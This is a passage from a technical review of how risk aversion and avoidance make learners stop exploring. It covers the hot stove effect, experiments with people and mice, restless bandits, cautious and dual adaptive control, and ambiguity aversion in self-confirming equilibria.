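A learner that averages its payoffs ignores how many it has seen. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior distribution over possible true means and changes its belief less when it has little data. This removes the bias in one sense but not in another.

Suppose each learner faces a different option and knows that the option's true mean was drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. Each learner draws twice from its option, then ten more times if its estimate is positive or once more if it is negative. Denrell proves that the learners' average final estimate is exactly zero, and that the same holds for any rule that sets the size of the second sample by the first estimate. This is because a rational learner that expected its next draws to lower its estimate would lower the estimate now.

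Yet most of the learners end up with estimates below zero. In 10 million simulated cases, 53.4% did so when individual payoffs had a variance of 1, and 57.7% when the variance was 5. The learners below zero have seen few payoffs, so their estimates stay close to the prior. Those above zero have seen more, and some hold strongly positive estimates, which balance the larger number of mildly negative ones. More than half of the learners therefore believe that their option has a negative mean, even though they all know that only half of all options do.

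Unlike a learner that stores only an average, the Bayesian learner at least tracks its uncertainty about the options it gave up on. If it later has to use one of them, it can take into account that its low estimate is very uncertain.

Even the best policy does not avoid the effect. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) considers a risk-neutral learner choosing between a sure payoff and an uncertain option whose payoffs are symmetrically distributed around the same mean. The learner may come to prefer the sure payoff even if it learns optimally. Once it settles on the sure payoff, it learns nothing more about the uncertain option, and further trials of an option that looks inferior may not be worthwhile.

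### Overestimated and underestimated danger

In all these models, the learner has a single estimate of each option's average payoff and avoids the option when that estimate is low. If low payoffs come from danger, avoidance preserves overestimates of the danger but not underestimates, because a learner that underestimates the danger returns to the option and can discover the truth, perhaps painfully. So the hot stove effect explains why a learner misses safe rewards, but not why it would keep believing that braking on ice is safe.

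A belief of that kind persists only if something else sustains it. The delivery robot kept its belief about braking because doubt about Road B's reward stopped it from testing that belief.

The hot stove effect influences beliefs about pay and beliefs about braking differently. Robots that try B and leave after a disappointing day will tend to underestimate its pay, because the robots with lucky days stay on. The departing robots' beliefs about braking remain unchanged, right or wrong, unless ice made the day disappointing. Whether avoidance leaves a robot underestimating a danger therefore depends on what it believed at the outset and whether that belief influenced its decision to leave.

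### Disasters too rare to have happened yet

A learner may also underestimate a danger because it is rare. The usual drift away from risk depends on how the payoffs are distributed. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* finds that learners can come to look risk-seeking when the uncertain option has negative skew, meaning that it usually yields a little more than its average and occasionally far less. Most small samples make such an option look better than it is, so most learners keep choosing it.

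Suppose each try of an option has a 99% chance of paying 1 and a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 150, while a safe alternative always pays 0. The option's true mean is about −0.5, so even a risk-neutral learner should refuse it. But after 20 tries, about 82% of learners (0.99^20) will have seen only payoffs of 1.

The other 18% overestimate the danger. If they stopped at their first disaster, it makes up at least one in 20 of their tries, so the rate in their records is at least five times the true rate of 1%. They stay away, which in this case is the right choice. The majority underestimate the danger and continue, and they correct their estimate only when the disaster happens. That takes 100 tries on average, and 37% of learners who make 100 tries still have not met it.

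Making fewer tries does not improve a learner's information. After five tries, 95% of learners have seen no disaster. Applying CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, to a record with no bad outcomes does not help either. Aversion to ignorance does help here. Under the worst-case rule with the one-tenth threshold, a learner that has seen no disaster in 20 tries still allows for disaster rates of up to 11%, so it refuses the option. It would accept only after 347 tries without a disaster, and only 3% of learners would get that far.

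Skew in the payoffs therefore changes which learner is in more danger. A learner that backs off after a bad result mostly misses out on rewards when payoffs are symmetric. When the payoffs include a rare disaster, the learner in more danger is one that trusts its good results, and a cautious learner that also trusts them is no safer each time it tries the option.

### Experiments with people

In most experiments on this subject, people choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons and see only the payoff of the button they pressed. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students in Kyoto make 400 choices in each of three such problems. In the first, one button always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, a mean of 3.2.

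The hot stove effect should push people toward the sure button after they have drawn some zeros. But people also rely on small samples, in which a rare outcome often fails to appear, so they should underestimate the chance of a zero and favor the risky button. The students chose the risky button 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the 48 people who faced the same problem in an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev. Fujikawa concludes that the hot stove effect is stronger than the earlier work suggested, and about as important as the neglect of rare outcomes.

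Individual students varied widely around this average. Eight of the 42 chose the risky button on fewer than 5% of their turns. Three of them pressed it exactly once in 400 turns, the pattern the hot stove effect would produce at its strongest. Two others never pressed it, so they had no bad experience to react to.

In the third problem, the risky button paid 32 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, again a mean of 3.2 against a sure 3. The students chose the risky button only 22% of the time, and twenty of them chose it on fewer than 5% of their turns. This effect is large, but it can't separate the two explanations because both tendencies now favour the sure button.

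A better test would also show people what the other button would have paid, which removes the hot stove effect but not the reliance on small samples. Fujikawa's experiment had no such condition. The comparison between 48% and 63% is only suggestive because it involves different people in different laboratories.

Other work supports the idea that rarity and skew matter. Erev and Haruvy (2008) review the basic research in *Learning and the Economics of Small Decisions* and find that people underweight rare events, explore too much when they have few options and explore too little when they have many. Teodorescu and Erev found in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives* that people's willingness to explore depends on how trying something new usually turns out. We would therefore expect people to explore too little where new things mostly disappoint, and too much where they mostly go well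 but occasionally go very badly.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. The overview *Hot Stove Effect* describes research by Dittmar and Duchin on the careers of chief executives and finance chiefs. Managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. The hot stove effect predicts this, but a bankruptcy could also change a manager's preferences or teach them something true about debt.

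### Mice and a new object

An animal may avoid something because it believes the thing is dangerous, or because it gives bad outcomes extra weight whatever it believes. Shen and Dayan, in *Risking your Tail*, built a model that includes both causes and fitted it to data from 26 mice in an experiment by Akiti and colleagues, who placed an unfamiliar object near one corner of an arena the mice already knew. The object was harmless, and no predator appeared.

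All the mice began with cautious visits, keeping their tails behind them. Seventeen later approached more confidently, with their tails exposed to the object. The other nine, which the researchers call timid, never did so during the experiment.

In the model, a mouse believes that a predator may detect it, and that the risk rises the longer it stays at the object. Each visit without an attack lowers the mouse's estimate of the risk. The mouse also maximises CVaR at its own level of caution, so it gives a possible attack more weight than the attack's probability alone would. A bonus for exploring draws the mouse to the object. This bonus shrinks while the mouse investigates and grows back while it is away.

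In the model fits, the bravest mice had a loose prior belief about danger, which a few safe visits could change. The timid mice had a firm, pessimistic prior. They made only short visits, which gave them little evidence about the danger of longer ones, so their beliefs hardly moved. Like Twain's cat, they were too cautious to find out that they overestimated the danger, but they had started with that overestimate rather than learning it from a bad experience.

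It is much less clear that aversion to bad outcomes contributed to the behaviour. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* pointed out that the effects of priors and risk aversion should differ over time, because experience gradually overrides a prior while risk aversion persists, but the data were not sufficient to distinguish them. Shen and Dayan found that a risk-neutral version of the model, in which only the priors varied between mice, fitted equally well. No single prior combined with varying levels of CVaR could reproduce the full range of behaviour. If anything, the mice are evidence for differences in belief. Another reviewer considered the task too simple to establish what any mouse believed, and wanted the model presented as a hypothesis.

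The two causes of timidity call for different remedies. If a mouse is timid because of its prior, enough safe exposure will cure it. The model predicts that even the timid mice would eventually approach with confidence, since every visit gives them more evidence that the object is safe, though this might take a very long time. Forcing them to stay near the object would speed up the process. But a mouse that is averse to bad outcomes could know the true odds and still stay away. To tell the two causes apart, experimenters would have to follow the same animals until the animals had learned the odds, probably in several environments.

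### Options that change while nobody tries them

In the hot stove models, an abandoned option stays as it was. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among uncertain options, and it is called restless if the options change whether or not anyone chooses them. *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* (Biele, Erev and Ert, 2009) reports two experiments in which the risky option's payoffs depended on a hidden state that changed at random.

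The typical participant did not learn to be risk-averse, contrary to the hot stove prediction. People were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss. But they were also more likely to choose the risky option right after losing on it than after a safe choice, so a single loss did not immediately make them avoid it. Biele and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people recall a few past experiences from similar situations, so a loss in what looks like a bad period need not make them think worse of the option in a good one.

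These experiments show that learning from experience does not always make learners more risk-averse. The mechanism requires a learner that abandons an option after poor results and has no reason to try it again. The experiments do not refute it, because an option that changes gives the learner a reason to return.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) works out how strong that reason should be. In the paper's model, each option has a true value that drifts at random, and the learner sees it only through noisy payoffs. Volatility is the variance of the drift at each step, and stochasticity is the variance of the noise. Both make the learner less certain of the option's value, and many standard methods respond to either by exploring more.

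Piray measures the value of exploration by imagining a learner that can keep trying one option or retire on a fixed salary. The exploration bonus is the salary at which the learner is indifferent between the two, minus its current estimate of the option's value. Piray proves that this bonus never falls as volatility rises and never rises as noise increases. Noise cannot make exploration more valuable because a learner with clear observations could always add random noise to them and copy a learner with poor ones. Volatility can raise the bonus because it creates new changes for the learner to discover, and the learner can keep the option if it has improved or retire if it has worsened.

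In simulations with four options and 200 steps, ignoring the difference considerably increased regret. The figures below are average total regret, with later losses counting for less.

| Method | Only noise differs between options | Only volatility differs between options |
|---|---|---|
| Never explores | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Upper confidence bound | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 104.8 | 141.8 |
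| Piray's rule | 74.0 | 103.3 |

The upper confidence bound method adds a bonus for any uncertainty, and Thompson sampling tries options in proportion to their chance of being best. When options differed only in noise, both methods did worse than an agent that never explored, because they kept returning to options whose payoffs carried little information. When options differed in volatility, never exploring was by far the worst policy. In another simulation, an agent unable to recognise noise as noise explored the noisy options 2.6 times as often as one that estimated both noise and volatility correctly. According to Piray, nobody has yet tested these predictions in experiments on people or animals.

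Piray's learners are risk-neutral and face no disasters, so the result measures the value of information but not the harm done in collecting it. Still, it suggests that avoidance does the most harm in volatile environments, where a cautious learner explores less when it should explore more. In a noisy but stable environment, exploring little may be close to the best policy.

Suppose a learner knows an option's value exactly when it stops trying it, and the variance of its estimate then grows by 0.04 per step. The standard deviation reaches 1 after 25 steps and 2 after 100. If the learner adds one standard deviation to its estimate as an exploration bonus, the option looks better the longer it goes untried, and the learner eventually tries it again. If it instead subtracts one standard deviation as a precaution, the option looks worse with every step. This penalty grows faster when the environment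 changes faster, so the learner has a stronger reason to stay away even if the option has long since become safe.

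## A controller that stops testing the system it steers

The learners described so far stopped learning because they avoided an option, but a learner can also stop because it acts too gently. In control engineering, a controller adjusts an input, such as the flow from a pump, to hold an output at a target. If it lacks a good estimate of how strongly the output responds, it has to change the input to get one. A controller that makes smaller changes when its estimate is uncertain therefore learns less, and may eventually almost stop changing the input. Wittenmark (1971) described this problem, which engineers still call turn-off, in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

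### The cautious input

The simplest example is an integrator, a system whose output stays where it is until something moves it, like the water level in a tank:

next output = output + gain × input + noise.

The target is zero, and the noise has mean zero and variance 1. Only the gain is unknown, and the controller has an estimate *b* of it with variance *p*.

Let *y* be the current output and *u* the input. If the gain were exactly *b*, an input of −*y*/*b* would bring the next output to zero on average. A controller that uses this input, and so treats its estimate as the truth, is called certainty-equivalent. A cautious controller instead minimises the expected squared error of the next output, averaged over all the gains it considers possible. That expectation is

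(*y* + *bu*)² + *pu*² + 1.

The *pu*² term is the extra spread that comes from not knowing the gain, and it grows with the size of the input. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives the cautious input,

*u* = −*by*/(*b*² + *p*).

This is the certainty-equivalent input multiplied by *b*²/(*b*² + *p*), so it shrinks towards zero as the controller becomes less sure of the gain.

The controller is cautious only in a narrow sense. It minimises expected squared error, so it is risk-neutral about that cost. Its caution arises because squaring gives large errors more weight, and because it accounts for how its uncertainty about the system could cause them. It also plans only one step ahead, and Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the cautious input is exactly optimal when one step remains. The certainty-equivalent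 controller is bolder because it ignores its uncertainty, not because it is risk-neutral.

### What one input reveals

An input *u* reduces the variance of the gain estimate from *p* to *p*/(1 + *pu*²). Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) show this for a closely related system in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. Because the input is squared, a small input reveals very little about the gain.

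Suppose *b* is 0.1 and *p* is 1, so the controller has little confidence that the gain is positive. The last column below leaves out the noise.

| Output now | Controller | Input | Variance left | Expected squared error at next step | Next output if the gain is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cautious | −0.5 | 80% | 25.75 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Certainty-equivalent | −50 | 0.04% | 2,501 | −45 |
| 0.5 | Cautious | −0.05 | 99.8% | 1.25 | 0.45 |
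| 0.5 | Certainty-equivalent | −5 | 3.8% | 26 | −4.5 |

At an output of 5, doing nothing has an expected squared error of 26, and the cautious input lowers this by only 0.25. The certainty-equivalent input removes nearly all the uncertainty but drives the output to −45 if the gain is 1.

If the gain stays at 1 and there is no noise, the cautious controller recovers quickly from an output of 5. Its first input raises its estimate of the gain to 0.28, which allows a larger second input, and the output goes from 5 to 4.5, 3.1 and 0.4. Its squared errors add up to about 30. The certainty-equivalent controller has a better estimate of the gain after one step, but its squared errors add up to 2,025, almost all from the one swing to −45. Sternby (1978), in *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator*, also finds that cautious control seems to work well in many cases, but calls the possibility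 of turn-off a serious drawback.

The cautious controller learns almost nothing at an output of 0.5. If the output and the estimate stayed the same, it would need nearly 400 steps to bring the variance down to 0.1. This hardly matters while the gain is constant, because an error of 0.5 is smaller than the typical noise and needs little correction.

### When the gain drifts

Equipment's gain changes as it wears. Suppose the gain moves by a random amount at each step, and the controller adds the variance of that movement to *p* to allow for this. The cautious input removes less than *b*²*y*² from the variance at each step, however large *p* has become. With an estimate of 0.1 and an output of 0.5, that limit is 0.0025. If the gain typically moves by more than 0.05 per step, each step adds more variance than it removes, and the rising variance makes the controller's inputs smaller still.

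In the lecture notes *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, Ritschel (2026) describes the same loop and notes that it usually starts when the gain or the input is small. He considers the cautious controller useful for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters but unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

In an integrator, turn-off eventually ends by itself. With almost no control, the noise accumulates, and after 100 steps the output has a standard deviation of 10. The cautious input grows in proportion to the output, so the controller starts to act and learn again. Suppose the output has reached 10 and the estimate is still 0.1 with a variance of 2, but the true gain has become −1. Without further noise, the first input pushes the output the wrong way, to 10.5, and the next two bring it to 8.5 and then to about 1. Most of the harm therefore comes from the period of inactivity rather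 than the restart. The same inactivity would do more harm in an unstable system, where errors grow by themselves. If they grow by 10% per step, an output of 0.5 reaches 8.7 in 30 steps.

A restart is violent only if the controller is overconfident as well as wrong. Suppose *p* is only 0.01 when the gain jumps from 0.1 to 1 and a disturbance pushes the output to 5. The cautious controller then applies an input of −25, which sends the output to −20. A certainty-equivalent controller with the same estimate would send it to −45, so caution still reduces the damage.

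In a report for NASA, Mookerjee (1988) tested controllers on a simplified linear model of how a helicopter's vibration responds to control inputs. The cautious controller turned off "in many instances" and its estimates converged slowly. A controller designed for active learning avoided both problems and did better than the baseline controller in repeated random simulations.

### Probing

An input moves the output now and also determines how much the controller will know later. In the 1960s Feldbaum introduced the term dual control for methods that take both effects into account. Probing means moving the input partly to gain information.

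In the worked case with an output of 5, an input of −3 gives an expected squared error of 32.1 at the next step, while the cautious input gives 25.75. But the input of −3 leaves only 10% of the variance, while the cautious input leaves 80%. A controller that looks one step ahead will always choose the cautious input over −3, but one that counts later steps may choose −3.

Klenske and Hennig work through a case with two steps. The last input follows the cautious formula, because nothing learned from it can be used later. The first input affects the estimate that the last one depends on. The expected cost of the first input has no closed form, so they approximate it by sampling. In their example, the best first inputs lie on either side of zero, and zero itself is worse. In *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, Åström and Helmersson (1986) computed the dual control law numerically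 for an integrator with a constant gain. For most larger problems, the exact solution is intractable.

Probing is worthwhile only if better knowledge lowers later costs. Wang and colleagues show that if the expected future cost does not depend on the input, the certainty-equivalent input can remain the best choice even when the controller would learn more from a different one.

Ignoring uncertainty does not guarantee learning either. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) explains why a certainty-equivalent learner may keep collecting data that cannot expose its errors. Suppose the output's own growth factor *a* and the gain are both unknown, and the controller always applies −0.5 times the output. Each step then multiplies the output by *a* − 0.5 × gain. This multiplier is 0.5 if the growth factor and gain are both 1, but also if the growth factor is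 2 and the gain is 3, so the learner cannot distinguish the two systems however much data it collects under this rule.

Klenske and Hennig simulated a case where such ignorance does harm after the task changes. A cart on an uneven rail first has to stay in place. Its position then does not matter for a few steps, after which it has to move to one side and then the other, with large penalties for errors. The certainty-equivalent controller learned little while the cart stood still, so it had a poor model when the target moved. Their approximate dual controller waited until errors carried no penalty and then explored aggressively. Over 50 runs its average loss was 1.96, compared with 2.49 for the certainty-equivalent controller and 1.75 for one given the true parameters. A controller with a standing reward for reducing uncertainty, similar to the exploration bonuses of reinforcement learning,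 did worst at 2.64 because it also explored while errors were heavily penalized. Klenske and Hennig did not test the cautious controller, but their results show that even a controller without any caution can be ill-prepared for a new task.

### Practical ways to keep a controller learning

Exact dual control is hard to compute, so engineers usually modify simpler controllers. Many of the approximations that Wittenmark (2002) reviews in *Adaptive dual control* start from the cautious controller and add some form of probing.

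The most direct change is to set a minimum input size. Whenever the cautious input is smaller, the controller applies the minimum in the same direction. With a minimum of 1, the variance in the worked case falls from 1 to 0.1 in nine steps. At an output of 0.5, the first step raises the expected squared error from 1.25 to 2.16. Ritschel notes that a minimum input does not prevent turn-off, but adds movement when it happens.

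A minimum input is wasteful once the controller has a good estimate of the gain. An alternative is to limit the variance *p* directly, for example by requiring each input to halve *p* whenever *p* exceeds the square of the estimate. The input then has to be at least 1/√*p*, which is 1 when *p* is 1 and 0.5 when *p* is 4. This rule requires a nonzero input when the cautious controller would turn off, and it can require much less once the estimate is good.

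Designers can also add a penalty for estimation error. In one version Ritschel gives, the input for the integrator becomes −*by*/(*b*² − *ρp*), where *ρ* sets the weight on information. A value of −1 gives the cautious controller, zero gives the certainty-equivalent one, and positive values give even larger inputs. In the worked case, *ρ* has to stay below 0.01. Above that, the reward for information grows faster than the expected loss from error, and the best input would be infinitely large.

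Finally, designers can add a small test signal to the cautious input, such as one that switches randomly between two values. The controller can apply it all the time or only at chosen moments. Applying it all the time helps the controller track a drifting gain, but disturbs the output even when there is nothing useful to learn.

### A risk-sensitive controller that values estimation

In these examples, caution came only from uncertainty about the gain. In *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control*, Dey and Moore (1997) added an aversion to bad outcomes and compared the resulting controller with a risk-neutral one on an integrator with a drifting gain. At each step, the gain keeps 95% of its value and changes by a random amount, and both controllers assume that this amount has a variance of 1.

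A controller that is only cautious can fail badly on this system. Without informative inputs, the estimate shrinks by 5% per step while its variance rises to about 10. After 50 steps, an estimate that started at 1 has fallen to 0.08, and the controller's input is less than 1% of the error it should correct.

Dey and Moore's two controllers both look one step ahead and receive credit for inputs whose effects are hard to predict, because those effects carry information. In the risk-neutral controller, this credit halves the variance term in the cautious formula, so the controller falls between the cautious and certainty-equivalent ones. In the worked case with an output of 5, its input would be about −1, which would leave 51% of the variance. The risk-sensitive controller uses the same cost but minimises the expected value of exp(θ × cost), which gives very large costs disproportionate weight.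 Because both controllers receive the same credit for learning, comparing them isolates the effect of risk sensitivity.

Dey and Moore then simulated both controllers with incorrect assumptions about the noise. In one simulation, successive changes in the gain were correlated, although the controllers assumed they were independent. In the other, the changes had a variance of 4, although the controllers assumed it was 1. The risk-sensitive controller had the lower cost in both.

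This is direct evidence against the idea that risk aversion always makes a learning controller worse when its assumptions fail. But it comes from two simulations, and Dey and Moore used a different θ in each, with no general rule for choosing it. They scored the controllers by average squared output although the target was 1, so the score does not quite measure how well each one tracked the target. They also did not compare the accuracy of the gain estimates, so the risk-sensitive controller may have scored better by avoiding large swings, without learning any more about the gain.

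The algebra suggests more specifically why the credit for estimation matters. For small θ and no credit, risk sensitivity always makes the one-step input smaller, which would make turn-off worse. With the credit that Dey and Moore used, it makes the input smaller only when the error the controller expects to remain is more than half the standard deviation of its prediction. Below that, it makes the input slightly larger. So near the target, where turn-off is most likely, this risk-averse controller tests the system a little more than the risk-neutral one.

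### Short-sightedness and the cost of doing nothing

Much stronger aversion to risk can also lead to probing if the controller plans ahead. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a controller that prepares for the worst gain in a given set and the worst disturbances. The controller guarantees that its total expected cost stays below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance. It acts as though its estimate were correct when it has enough data, and otherwise adds a random component to its input to learn more.

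In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable system, this controller is also inactive for the first three steps, because testing is not yet worthwhile. But once the state of the system makes it so, the controller randomises its input for one step and quickly learns the gain.

Planning for the worst case does not always require probing. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) studies a system in which the gain is known but the factor that multiplies the output at each step is not. The factor lies between −Δ and Δ, disturbances are at most 1, and the controller tries to minimize the largest error. Ho proves that the lowest bound on that error any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. A disturbance can move the output from 0 to 1 without revealing the factor, and the next step can multiply that error by Δ and add another disturbance. The optimal controller never probes. It rules out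 factors that contradict its data and acts on the midpoint of those that remain.

The two results differ partly because the unknown quantities are different. A growth factor can be learned whenever the output is away from zero, but a gain can be learned only by applying an input. The controllers are also judged differently. Rantzer's is judged by its total penalty over time, so a probe can be worthwhile if it reduces later penalties enough. Ho's is judged by its single worst error, so better control later can't make up for an error that a probe caused.

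A long horizon is also not enough by itself. The cautious delivery robot planned over all 100 trips and still never tried road B, because road A gave it a known reward and trying B could only lower its worst case. Rantzer's controller has no equivalent of road A. If it leaves an unstable system alone, the error keeps growing, and its worst case includes that growth. The one-step cautious controller ignores most of that growth, so it can turn off even when its only aversion to risk comes from squaring the error.

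## Ambiguity aversion and the refusal of information

A controller that has turned off may start again when noise pushes its output far enough from the target, but many learners get no such push. They repeat one action, and because everything they observe agrees with their beliefs, they see no reason to try another. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2016) relates it to where learning controllers end up in the long run.

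### A rest point with false beliefs

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the learner takes the best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything it observes while taking that action. The beliefs can still be false about every action it doesn't take. The cautious delivery robot was in such an equilibrium. Road A yielded 1 per trip, as the robot expected, and nothing it observed there could resolve its doubt about Road B.

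Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, asked how these rest points depend on a learner's attitude to ambiguity, the economists' word for not knowing the probabilities. They use a softer rule than planning for the worst model. The learner works out an action's expected payoff under each model it considers possible, applies an increasing function φ to each of these payoffs, averages the results using its beliefs about the models, and converts the average back into a payoff:

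value = φ⁻¹(average of φ(expected payoff under each model)).

If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the ordinary expected payoff, and the learner is ambiguity-neutral. If φ flattens as payoffs rise, as the square root does, models with low expected payoffs count for more than their probability. As φ becomes ever more curved, the rule approaches worst-case choice. The rule adds no penalty for chance within a model, so it values a gamble with known odds at its mean payoff.

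Suppose a known option pays 1. An untried option is worth either 0.44 or 1.76 on average, and the learner considers these equally likely. The mean is 1.10, so a neutral learner tries it. A learner that averages the square roots of the two values gets (0.663 + 1.327)/2 = 0.995, which converts back to a payoff of 0.99, so it stays with the known option. If the untried option is really worth 1.76, the learner gives up 0.76 every period and never observes anything that contradicts its beliefs.

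### Why the set of rest points grows

The 2015 theorem generalises this example. Any self-confirming equilibrium for learners with a given degree of ambiguity aversion is also an equilibrium for more averse learners, so the set of equilibria never shrinks as aversion rises. The theorem assumes that learners observe their own payoffs and don't choose at random, and that the environment stays the same.

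To see why it holds, take a mildly averse learner at rest on some option *k*, and keep its beliefs fixed while raising its aversion. The learner has used *k* for so long that it knows its average payoff. No ambiguity about *k* remains, so its value doesn't change. Any other option *a* may still be ambiguous, and greater aversion can only lower its value. In symbols,

V_strong(*k*) = V_mild(*k*) ≥ V_mild(*a*) ≥ V_strong(*a*).

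The middle inequality holds because the mildly averse learner had already settled on *k*. The more averse learner therefore has no reason to leave *k* either.

Neutral learners can also fall into such traps, and the theorem does not rule this out. In the example, a neutral learner refuses the untried option if it thinks the good value has a probability below 42%. The square-root learner refuses below 51%, and a worst-case learner refuses at any probability short of certainty. The square-root learner's mild aversion therefore changes the outcome only for probabilities between 42% and 51%. Below that range, pessimism is enough to trap a learner without any ambiguity aversion.

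In some games, however, no belief can trap a neutral player. In one game that Battigalli and colleagues analyse, the player can take a sure payment, say 1.25, or play one of two guessing games against strangers. In each, the player guesses whether the stranger has picked heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one, and the high-stakes game pays 4 or nothing. A neutral player always considers at least one of the guesses 50% likely or more to be right, so it values the high-stakes game at 2 or more. The low-stakes game is worth only 1.5 at a rest point, because the strangers there split evenly between heads and tails. Neutral players therefore all end up in the high-stakes game.

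An ambiguity-averse player may instead believe that the strangers in an untried game either all pick heads or all pick tails, with equal probability. With this belief, the player's aversion creates the trap. If φ(U) is −e^(−αU), the player can settle in the low-stakes game once α reaches about 0.26. Once α reaches about 2.4, the player can settle for the sure payment and never play.

Random choice can remove the effect of ambiguity aversion. A player who guesses by tossing a coin averages 2 in the high-stakes game, whatever the strangers do. Battigalli and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion does not change the set of equilibria if players observe their payoffs and can commit to random choices.

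The square-root learner has difficulty committing to a random choice. It would value a random device that picks the untried option 47% of the time at 1.02, more than the sure 1. But once the device has picked the untried option, following through is worth only 0.99, so the learner would rather take the sure 1. Epsilon-greedy exploration works as a commitment because it makes the random choice regardless of the learner's preferences.

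The theorem also does not apply when a learner gets the same information whatever it does. The learner then discovers the reward from every option, so no ambiguity is left for it to avoid.

### When the learner values what it might find out

The learners in the 2015 paper care only about their current payoff. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, consider a learner that also cares about future payoffs and so may experiment. It adds up the values of successive periods, giving less weight to later ones.

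In the example, a little patience is enough to make the square-root learner try the untried option. Suppose one try reveals what the option is worth. By trying it, the learner gives up 0.01 now, the difference between 1 and 0.99. It can then use whichever option is better, and it values this at 1.35 per period. It therefore tries the option if it gives the next period more than about 3% of the weight of the current one. If each period has 90% of the weight of the one before, a neutral learner tries the option when it gives the good value a probability above 7%, and the square-root learner when it gives it more than 8%. The earlier thresholds were 42% and 51%, so the gap has almost closed. A worst-case learner still refuses, however patient it is, for the same reason as the delivery robot.

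A patient learner may still not find the best option. The 2019 paper proves that even a learner that values experiments ends up at a self-confirming equilibrium, as long as one of its models correctly predicts what it will observe. The value of further experiments eventually vanishes, and from then on the learner takes the action that looks best.

The paper's main example is an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. The learner bets on black or yellow each period and sees only whether it has won. It considers three shares of yellow equally likely: two thirds, one third and none. With mild ambiguity aversion and modest patience, a reasonable plan is to bet on yellow once, keep betting on yellow if it wins, and otherwise return to black for good. If two thirds of the balls are yellow, this learner has a one-in-three chance of losing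 its first bet and then betting on black, the worse colour, forever. A learner with the same patience but three times the aversion never bets on yellow, so in that case it is certain to stay with the worse colour.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that when only one action is ambiguous, an ambiguity-averse learner stops experimenting no later than a neutral learner with the same starting beliefs. If the averse learner ends up with the best action, so does the neutral one. In such problems, learners can get stuck on the same actions whatever their aversion, because a neutral learner with different beliefs could get stuck on them too. But aversion changes how likely a learner with given beliefs is to get stuck on them.

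The comparison can reverse when several actions are ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, an aggressive bet wins 10 with probability 0.9 in good conditions and 0.1 in bad ones, and otherwise pays nothing. A conservative bet pays 5 in good conditions and 4 in bad ones, and not betting pays 4.2. The learner thinks good and bad conditions equally likely and cares only about the current period. If conditions are good, this is what happens:

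- A neutral learner bets aggressively. With probability one in nine, early losses convince it that conditions are bad. It then stops betting and never learns otherwise.
- A moderately averse learner bets conservatively, sees from the payoff of 5 that conditions are good, and bets aggressively from then on.
- A very averse learner never bets, and learns nothing.

Moderate caution helps here because the less ambiguous bet is also the more informative one. Battigalli and colleagues think this combination is unlikely in practice, but it seems more likely for machines with good sensors, such as a robot that can inspect a road before driving on it.

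An averse learner may even value information more than a neutral one, if it can get the information without trying things. If the square-root learner could buy the truth about the untried option before its first choice, it would pay up to 0.34. The neutral learner would pay at most 0.28, since it is willing to try the option anyway. Battigalli and colleagues cite experiments by Anderson in which people explored less than ambiguity-neutral people would, given how much they would pay for information.

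Even cheap information can be unattractive if the learner expects not to act on it. In a two-period version of the urn, yellow has a share of either 5/12 or 1/4, and for a small fee the learner can bet on black and also see the colour of the drawn ball. A strongly ambiguity-averse learner would like to pay, and then bet on yellow if the ball is yellow. But after seeing a yellow ball, it would value a bet on yellow at only 0.321, less than the 0.333 for black, so a learner that foresees this does not pay the fee.

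### Learners that never doubt their models

So far, the learner's models have included the true one or one indistinguishable from it. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* studies learners whose models may all be wrong. Here the learner unconcerned about this possibility is the one at risk, because its long-run average payoff can be lower than a payoff it could have had for certain.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5, while a bet pays 1 or nothing. The bet wins 30% of the time, but the learner considers only two models, one in which it wins 60% of the time and one in which it wins 70%. As losses accumulate, Bayesian updating shifts the learner's belief to the 60% model, which is less inaccurate but still makes betting better than the safe option. The learner therefore bets forever and averages 0.3. More data cannot help, because the learner can only choose between these two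 models.

Lanzani's proposed learner becomes more cautious as its models fit worse. Its concern is

log-likelihood ratio / (*c* × number of observations),

where the ratio compares how well the learner's best model explains the record with how well the best of a wider set of alternatives does, and *c* is a constant. The greater the concern, the more weight the learner gives to unfavourable distributions close to its own models. With *c* at 0.05, it would take the bet about 22% of the time and average about 0.46. It keeps returning to the bet because its models explain the safe option perfectly, so its concern fades while it stays there. A smaller *c* brings the average closer to 0.5.

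Lanzani proves that, with a suitable *c*, this rule comes as close as desired to the safe guarantee in any given decision problem. When the learner's models are correct, the rule also loses almost nothing beyond what is lost to the traps that already catch ordinary learners. A learner with no concern lacks the first property, and one that always plans for the worst of its models lacks the second because it keeps preparing for possibilities that its data have made very unlikely. The results assume that learners care only about the current period.

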